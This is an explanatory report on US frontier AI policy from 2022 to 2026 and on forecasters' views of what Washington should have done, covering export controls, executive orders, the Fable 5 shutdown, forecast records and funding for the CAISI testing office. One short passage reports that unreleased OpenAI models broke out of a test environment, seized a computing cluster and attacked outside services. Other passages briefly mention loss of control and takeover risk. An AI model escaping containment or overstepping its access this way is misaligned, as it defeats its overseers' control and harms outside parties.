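# What the US government should have done differently about frontier AI: the debate among forecasters

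## What did the US government do about frontier AI, and who is judging it?

Frontier AI policy in the United States consists of federal orders, export rules and agreements covering the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the computer chips behind them. It began to take shape in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the best American AI chips. By the end of 2026, two presidents had expanded it, undone much of it and begun to restore parts of it. Professional and serious amateur AI forecasters argued about it at every step, and many now ask what the government should have done instead. They disagree about facts, such as how fast AI advances and how China would respond to an American slowdown, and about how much danger to accept for faster growth and better medicine.

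### The ideas behind the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, were frontier models in June 2026. A developer makes such a model by passing vast amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical settings, called weights, and adjusting them until the model's answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why export rules and security plans mention weights.

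Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Governments try to regulate it because it is physical and comes from very few places. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the companies involved in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China design the chips, and a handful of manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China can make them. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Algorithms are harder to track because people can send them by email. People who want to hold China back and people who want a treaty with it both propose counting chips.

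AI research automation means AI systems building better AI systems. A company that hands coding and experiments to its own models may get the next model sooner, and that model may be a better researcher than the last. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion" if it keeps accelerating. Forecasters dispute how much the loop would speed up progress, since ideas may come faster while experiments still have to wait for chips. They imagine it could eventually produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alexander fears that the world could go from ordinary politics to superintelligence within a year or two, too fast for even a competent government to respond, and that the likely result is either human extinction or rule by a small group of technology owners. The extinction risk depends on misalignment,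 which is when a system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety effort because each fears the other will get ahead. Two companies may both prefer another six months of testing, but neither waits because each expects to lose customers if it waits alone. Between countries, the same reasoning supports two opposite policies. Washington has mostly concluded that America must move faster, because slowing down alone would give China the lead. Alexander agrees that slowing down alone is dangerous, but concludes that the two countries should slow down together, under rules that each can verify the other is following.

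### What Washington did, 2022 to 2026

The US government's first large intervention in frontier AI was to restrict hardware exports. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China under export controls, rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or access abroad. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above a set level of sophistication would face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave mainly military reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), with weapons of mass destruction and military decision-making among the main concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, so most officials had not yet used a capable chatbot when the controls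 were announced.

Rules for domestic companies followed on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. The enforceable part for frontier developers was a duty to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Republicans and the industry considered this an overreach. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, as one of 78 measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and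 Actions* (2025).

In its last days the Biden administration had also tried to decide where in the world large AI clusters could be built. Its "diffusion rule" of January 15, 2025 set country-by-country allocations of chip computing power. It also placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The administration argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries.

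The White House published Trump's own programme, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). It opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its first recommendation is to remove red tape, but it also calls for better ways of testing models and stricter enforcement of chip controls.

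Chip export policy changed several times. In April 2025, Trump banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip built to fit under the Biden-era limits, and in July he lifted the ban. On December 8 he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Commerce Department wrote this into its licensing policy on January 13, 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Butler's *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) puts the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's. The government takes a 25% cut of the sales. Sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips were still not allowed.

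Congress passed no frontier AI law in these years, but some states did. California in September 2025 and New York that December enacted laws requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* follows this history bill by bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump moved against state regulation of AI with executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directs the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatens states that have "onerous" ones with the loss of some broadband money.

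The mood changed in April 2026, after Anthropic gave a restricted set of users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a review of models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May, telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A separate clause rules out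 reading the section on early access as authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the same administration used export law to force two models offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5, an adapted version of Mythos, on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received a directive on June 12 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Some users regained access to a version of Mythos on June 26, Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz note in CNA's *Can America avoid a 'Jack Ma moment'?*. Fable 5 returned worldwide after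 the government relaxed the controls on June 30, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was due on August 1, according to Axios. The midterm elections for Congress followed on November 3.

### The people keeping score

The most ambitious critics work at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research while the US and China race. Its successor, *Plan A*, came out in July 2026. It runs to 2040 and describes what the team thinks America should do, with a US–China agreement at the centre. Both use a method the group calls scenario scrutiny. They write out a plausible story in which someone adopts a policy, month by month if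 necessary, and check whether the policy still helps once the story includes rivals and accidents. The method exposes vague plans quickly, but it may also make a vivid story more persuasive than its probability warrants.

The Forecasting Research Institute works in nearly the opposite way. It grew out of the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments produced the term "superforecaster" for a person with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Every month since June 2025, the institute has asked the same expert panel, called LEAP, for forecasts about AI. Early on, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

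Metaculus is a website where anyone can put a probability on a question and build up a public score. Epoch AI mostly tracks how much compute companies use and how well models do on tests, and much of the wider argument relies on its data. The argument takes place largely on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and worry about superintelligence has been a regular topic there ever since. The EA Forum is the meeting place of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Alexander's blog reaches a broader public. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player, writes very long commentaries on AI news as it happens. Peter Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster who co-founded the think tank Rethink Priorities, writes more directly about policy.

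These sources are connected through people and funding, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander discloses having co-written *AI 2027* and part of *Plan A*, and having recommended grants to groups that build the monitoring technology the plan needs. Epoch AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began inside Rethink Priorities, are among the best-represented organisations in LEAP's policy group. Anthony Aguirre helped found both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropy with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has funded Metaculus, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute.

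Many of them came to forecasting through AI safety, which probably biases their judgement. The people willing to spend years predicting AI were those who already thought it might be catastrophic, and they are quick to see a missing safeguard as a blunder and slower to consider the downsides of having one. LEAP offers a partial check on this bias, because most of its members have other careers. In its first three rounds, 32 of 408 comparisons between professional groups showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the number expected by chance. That is reassuring about forecasts of AI progress, but it is little help in assessing judgements about policy, which depend more on values.

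Some forecasters with the same training want AI to go faster. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett all worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize in 2025, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work. They have read the same graphs as Kokotajlo and concluded that the gains from automation are enormous and that delay is itself a serious harm. Their business also profits from acceleration, so their bias is at least as plain as the safety camp's. Alexander names two accelerationists from outside forecasting, the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as the most likely to object to *Plan A*.

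### What would count as a mistake

After the Fable shutdown, Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that "we should never have been here". He may be right, but officials can make good decisions and still get a bad outcome. It is fairer to judge their decisions by what they knew, or could have found out, at the time.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that in 2023 an official saw a one in ten chance that a company would, within three years, build a model able to find serious flaws in most major software, and that a government with no testing team would then lose fifty times what the team would have cost. The expected loss is five times the team's cost, so the team is worth funding even if it prevents only a quarter of the damage. It would still have been worth funding if no such model had appeared, which had a nine in ten chance of happening, though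 critics would then have called it a waste. The arrival of Mythos adds little to the case for funding the team. That case depends on whether one in ten was a reasonable estimate in 2023, which in turn depends on how well anyone could foresee the pace of AI.

Dates therefore matter a lot. A warning published in 2023 is evidence of what officials could have known, whereas the same warning published in July 2026 mostly reflects what was already in the news. The alternative also has to be one the government could have carried out with the legal powers, staff and votes it had or could have obtained.

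Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply, so there is no record of what the rule would have done. Forecasters try to fill such gaps with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some policy or event occurs. For example, they might compare the chance of a disaster by 2035 if the US and China sign an agreement with the chance if they do not. These forecasts are useful but easy to misread. Governments are more likely to sign such an agreement after a bad scare, so a disaster may look more likely with an agreement than without one, even if the agreement helps.

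Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone could predict the future perfectly. Alexander is willing to slow AI down because he thinks the alternative would be catastrophic, and he expects even the slower path to bring cures and growth sooner than most accelerationists predict. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can accept that a delay would make AI somewhat safer and still think this doesn't justify the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

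## Could the government have known how fast AI would advance?

Most published forecasts underestimated how fast AI would advance between 2023 and 2026. An official who read them would have learned that AI was improving quickly but would still have been surprised by the pace, especially in mathematics, hacking and company revenue. A minority of forecasters came much closer, but in 2023 officials had little evidence to help them decide which forecasters to believe.

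### What officials could have read in 2023 and 2024

The landmark forecast of the early 2020s was a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as one guide, and when developers would have that much. The estimated dates centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra was right about most of what drove progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but the original date now looks about twenty years too late. An official who planned around 2043 would have left the hardest decisions to a president elected in about 2040.

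Estimates of the danger varied even more. In the XPT, a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by the same date at 25%. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked how to interpret the difference. The definitions differ, which explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

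In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Its predictions have held up fairly well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade.

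Mainstream researchers were giving officials a very different forecast. A December 2024 survey reached more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A careful official in 2024 would probably have trusted the surveyed researchers over the essayist, and would have been wrong about mathematics by decades.

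### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

The record for 2025 is much better, because several groups wrote down numbers in advance. Around the start of the year, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand by the end of it, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had come through social media and a newsletter, and they were fairly junior. They already expected fast progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

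| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
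| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents predicted most of the test results well but revenue badly. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct start of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges and 70% of the Cybench ranges contained it.

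The forecasting errors on hacking and weapons matter most for a government. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, and some failed to extend the existing trend. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. They underestimated both abilities a few months before Mythos, even though they already worried about AI disasters.

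The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake, at least at first. *AI 2027* contained dated numerical predictions, and in February 2026 the team compared each with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. The scenario had a leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June, but OpenAI reached it in October, although its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. A plain average over all 15 predictions would have given 75%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which it considered less informative than what the models could do.

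The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team now thinks the real lead was two months at most. This error matters for policy because a company with so small a lead has much less time to stop and test.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November the same team put one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

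Their dates moved just as much. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in a single quarter (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August it was November 2027, while his teammate Eli Lifland, looking at the same evidence, gave an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Officials could not have got a single date to plan around from them.

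Todd's review, published on October 24, 2026, compares these groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when those leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. Some promises were further off than that. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best model still failed about a fifth of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

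Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted AI's leap in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

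Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted a result midway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. Early on, each step of progress tends to multiply the score, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The AI Digest respondents avoided this mistake on FrontierMath. They correctly predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

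One weakness of Todd's verdict is that AI advanced unusually fast in the 18 months he scored, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress looks wise in such a period. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The commentator Richard Hanania builds on this point in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that the people who said AI would improve very fast were clearly right, but that the disruption to work and daily life many of them also expected has yet to appear.

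### The expert panel

Officials who preferred established experts to scenario writers could have turned to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. In 2025 the institute described three possible states of the world at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. In LEAP's best-known early result, which many people misread, the institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

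Within days, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from, so someone who picks "rapid" may only mean that it is closer to the truth than the other two. A deeper problem then emerged on the EA Forum. The institute had asked what share of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. A panellist who is sure that 23 out of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" answers 23%. A panellist who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it, and otherwise none, might give the same answer despite having a completely different view of the future. Nobody can recover a probability from such answers, and the institute corrected its wording. An official who had quoted the 23% in a briefing as the experts' probability of rapid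 progress would have misreported the survey.

LEAP's other questions do not share this flaw, and the forecasts on them point to slow progress. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that it happens this century, so the year by which the experts thought it 50% likely would be some years later. The dates are late partly because the definition is strict. The AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

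The same survey included a forecast of how long a software task AI models could complete by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests them. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. Todd had predicted six hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Mythos, which nearly matched the experts' and superforecasters' year-end forecasts.

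LEAP's members have raised their estimates of AI's impact. Among those who rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

The panel's view of the dangers would have supported an official who favored caution. In the next survey, which ended on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. For the experts, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035, with most of the risk coming from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

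The experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In explaining their forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

In the same survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The forecasters who expected a late restriction had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. They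 were right about the form of this restriction but wrong about the timing. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), was closer to what happened. On that question, 93 forecasters put the chance of a US restriction on foreign access to generative AI services before 2026 at 1.9%. The directive on foreign nationals came less than six months after that deadline.

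By the end of 2025, an official could have known that AI would probably keep improving at the faster pace of the past year, and that the people who expected this had predicted test scores most accurately. The evidence suggested that dangerous abilities would arrive sooner rather than later. Serious forecasters still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

### Judging policies that nobody tried

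In May 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to estimate how much particular laws would help, which officials cannot learn from a forecast of AI's abilities. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. With so few answers, one participant changing their mind can move the median a long way, and Metaculus described the results' resilience as low to moderate.

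Most of the questions were conditional, and some asked how likely a policy was if a certain event happened first. Participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if none did. The bar for such a catastrophe was fairly low, since it only had to be serious enough for a leader or senior minister of one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Participants thought one was 80% likely by 2030.

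Participants also forecast how likely an outcome was under a given policy. The worry at the time was that programs built on chatbots would improve themselves by rewriting their own supporting code. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if the government left access to the models alone, 67% if it stopped models from calling themselves through their own software interfaces, and 60% if it also banned the open release of powerful models. They thought such policies were unlikely to become law, giving 7% to the access restrictions by 2027, 15% to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 16% to a US–China treaty on transparency about such runs by 2030. Biden's order created reporting duties for frontier developers about five months after these forecasts, so the participants underestimated how fast the government could act, as well as how fast it could reverse itself.

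Metaculus took the drop from 90% to 67% as a sign that access restrictions could do a lot of good. That may be true, but the drop doesn't establish it, because a government that restricted access by 2027 would probably also take AI seriously in other ways, and its other policies may explain some of the 23 points. The bias can also run the other way. If a treaty is signed after a scare, for example, the danger behind the scare can make the treaty look harmful even if it helps.

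Suppose there is a 50% chance of a warning incident, such as a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. The incident makes a safety law more likely to pass, and it also reveals a more dangerous world. The law halves the risk of serious harm in either case:

| | Chance the law passes | Harm without the law | Harm with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning incident | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| With no warning incident | 20% | 4% | 2% |

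Suppose there are 1,000 such worlds, 500 with a warning and 500 without. Of the 500 with a warning, 400 pass the law, and 80 of those suffer harm. Of the 500 without a warning, 100 pass the law, and two of those suffer harm. In total, 82 of the 500 worlds that pass the law suffer harm, or 16.4%. Among the 500 that do not pass it, 40 suffer harm after a warning and 16 without one, for a total of 56, or 11.2%.

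The law cuts the risk from 22% to 11%, since 220 of the 1,000 worlds would suffer harm if none passed it and 110 would if all did. But a forecaster who answered both questions perfectly would report a higher risk with the law than without it, because most of the worlds that pass it were already in trouble. A minister might wrongly conclude from those figures that the law was dangerous.

The remedy is to ask about each situation separately, as the rows of the table do, or to have forecasters imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. Separate questions help only with the differences that someone has thought of, and a coin toss is hard to take seriously when the policy is a treaty with China. In LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress, the world of rapid progress may also have fiercer competition or weaker rules, so the gap between 2% and 10% does not show how much safety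 a government would gain by slowing AI down.

Scenario scrutiny avoids this trap because it requires a story that spells out how a policy works and whether each company and government is still acting in its own interest at every step. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* includes the example of a law that makes AI companies pay for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it does not know whether the system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company keeps using the system, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts the system down, it gives up its lead. The prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The law might still prevent smaller harms, but its supporters would have to describe a different future in which it prevents a large one.

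The exercise also exposed a gap in the group's plan. The group wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. The group would probably not have found this problem by making a table of probabilities.

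A scenario can follow only one path, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its vividness can mislead. The group treats a convincing scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid. One reader objected that rational self-interest is a poor guide to how governments like Trump's behave. The AI Futures Project replied that needing a major player to act against its incentives counts against a plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. Another reader pointed out that every scenario depends on the unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce. Washington's reversal within ten days in June 2026 supports the sceptics, since few writers would have included it in a scenario.

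### Preparation or commitment

Better short-term forecasts would not have settled what the government should do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and worried forecasters each spent between 25 and 100 hours trying to find the source of their disagreement. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One of the best indicators they found that would be known by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what happens later, so officials who waited for the forecasters to agree would have acted too late.

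The government did not need forecasters to agree before it prepared. The 2023 estimates of catastrophe ran from about 2% to 25%, and even at 2% it would have made sense to hire people who could test models and to work out in advance which legal powers would apply in an emergency. These steps would have cost little compared with the possible losses, and they would have been useful against ordinary hacking and fraud even if AGI had turned out to be decades away.

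A strong commitment, such as halting frontier development or staking national policy on reaching superintelligence first, required much more confidence about timing than anyone's record supported in 2023 or even in 2025. Such a commitment could also backfire. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that loud warnings about imminent AGI helped persuade the White House that AI was critical to the nation's survival, and so sped up the development they were meant to slow. Marcus has a poor record of predicting AI capabilities, as the exchange over Schmidt's forecast shows, but his political argument does not depend on that record.

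The case for commitment was stronger by November 2026, when the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks this is quite possible but less likely than not, insisted in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

The government could have met that test by committing to a response without setting a date. Forecasters predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, even though they were bad at predicting when AGI would arrive, so officials could have decided early which results would trigger which measures. Suppose that at the start of 2025 the government had promised mandatory security testing for any developer whose model scored above 80% on Cybench. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey would have thought this requirement unlikely to take effect that year. Models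 passed 80% by December, about four months before Anthropic gave its first outside users access to Mythos.

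## Should Washington have built its own AI expertise sooner?

Tying rules to test results works only if someone in government can run the tests and interpret the results. Washington had very few such people and little money to hire more, and it learned most of what it knew about new models from the companies that made them. This lack of expertise is probably the most widely shared criticism of US policy on frontier AI. Members of Congress from both parties, OpenAI, several forecasters and Trump's science adviser have made some version of it.

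### A small office with a large job

The government saw the need for its own AI expertise by November 2023, when the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025). Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute's first year. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, compares this with the sums other governments announced for similar bodies in 2024: about $36 million in Canada, $55 million in the European Union and $135 million in the United Kingdom. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Canadian and European money was a one-off. But British officials committed more than ten times as much as Congress did, with the same published forecasts and a far smaller AI industry to watch, so a bigger American institute was a realistic choice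 in 2023.

Congress gave the office another $10 million in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government computers. Its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The November figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leave out the loan and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. By then the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director.

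CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. This arrangement has had some successes. Egan and colleagues note that in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and the UK institute had helped them find weaknesses in their models' safeguards. By mid-2026 the UK institute was more visible. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the safety documents they published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable, respectively. CAISI may have found problems that the companies or the government kept secret, but the difference is consistent with its smaller staff.

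Companies can also keep quiet about their own accidents. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, pointed out in August that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required it to.

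### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest argument for building expertise before regulating. It advises the government to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. It starts from four assumptions: AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it; a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and the institutions that provide this oversight take years to build. The case for starting early depends largely on the last assumption, because a department that could hire a good testing team in a month could wait for a clear danger.

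Winter and Bullock reject leaving everything to the market, because hardly anyone would let private buyers own nuclear weapons, and powerful AI may be as important militarily. They also reject strict rules written in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it irrelevant.

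Their programme would start by having companies publish their safety policies and privately report more sensitive details to a federal office, such as internal test results and how they guard their model weights. The Biden administration had proposed a similar reporting rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have meant about five companies each sending the Commerce Department one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea when the department asked for comments. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order. Once reporting works, auditors would check whether each company's safety policy is good enough and whether the company follows it.

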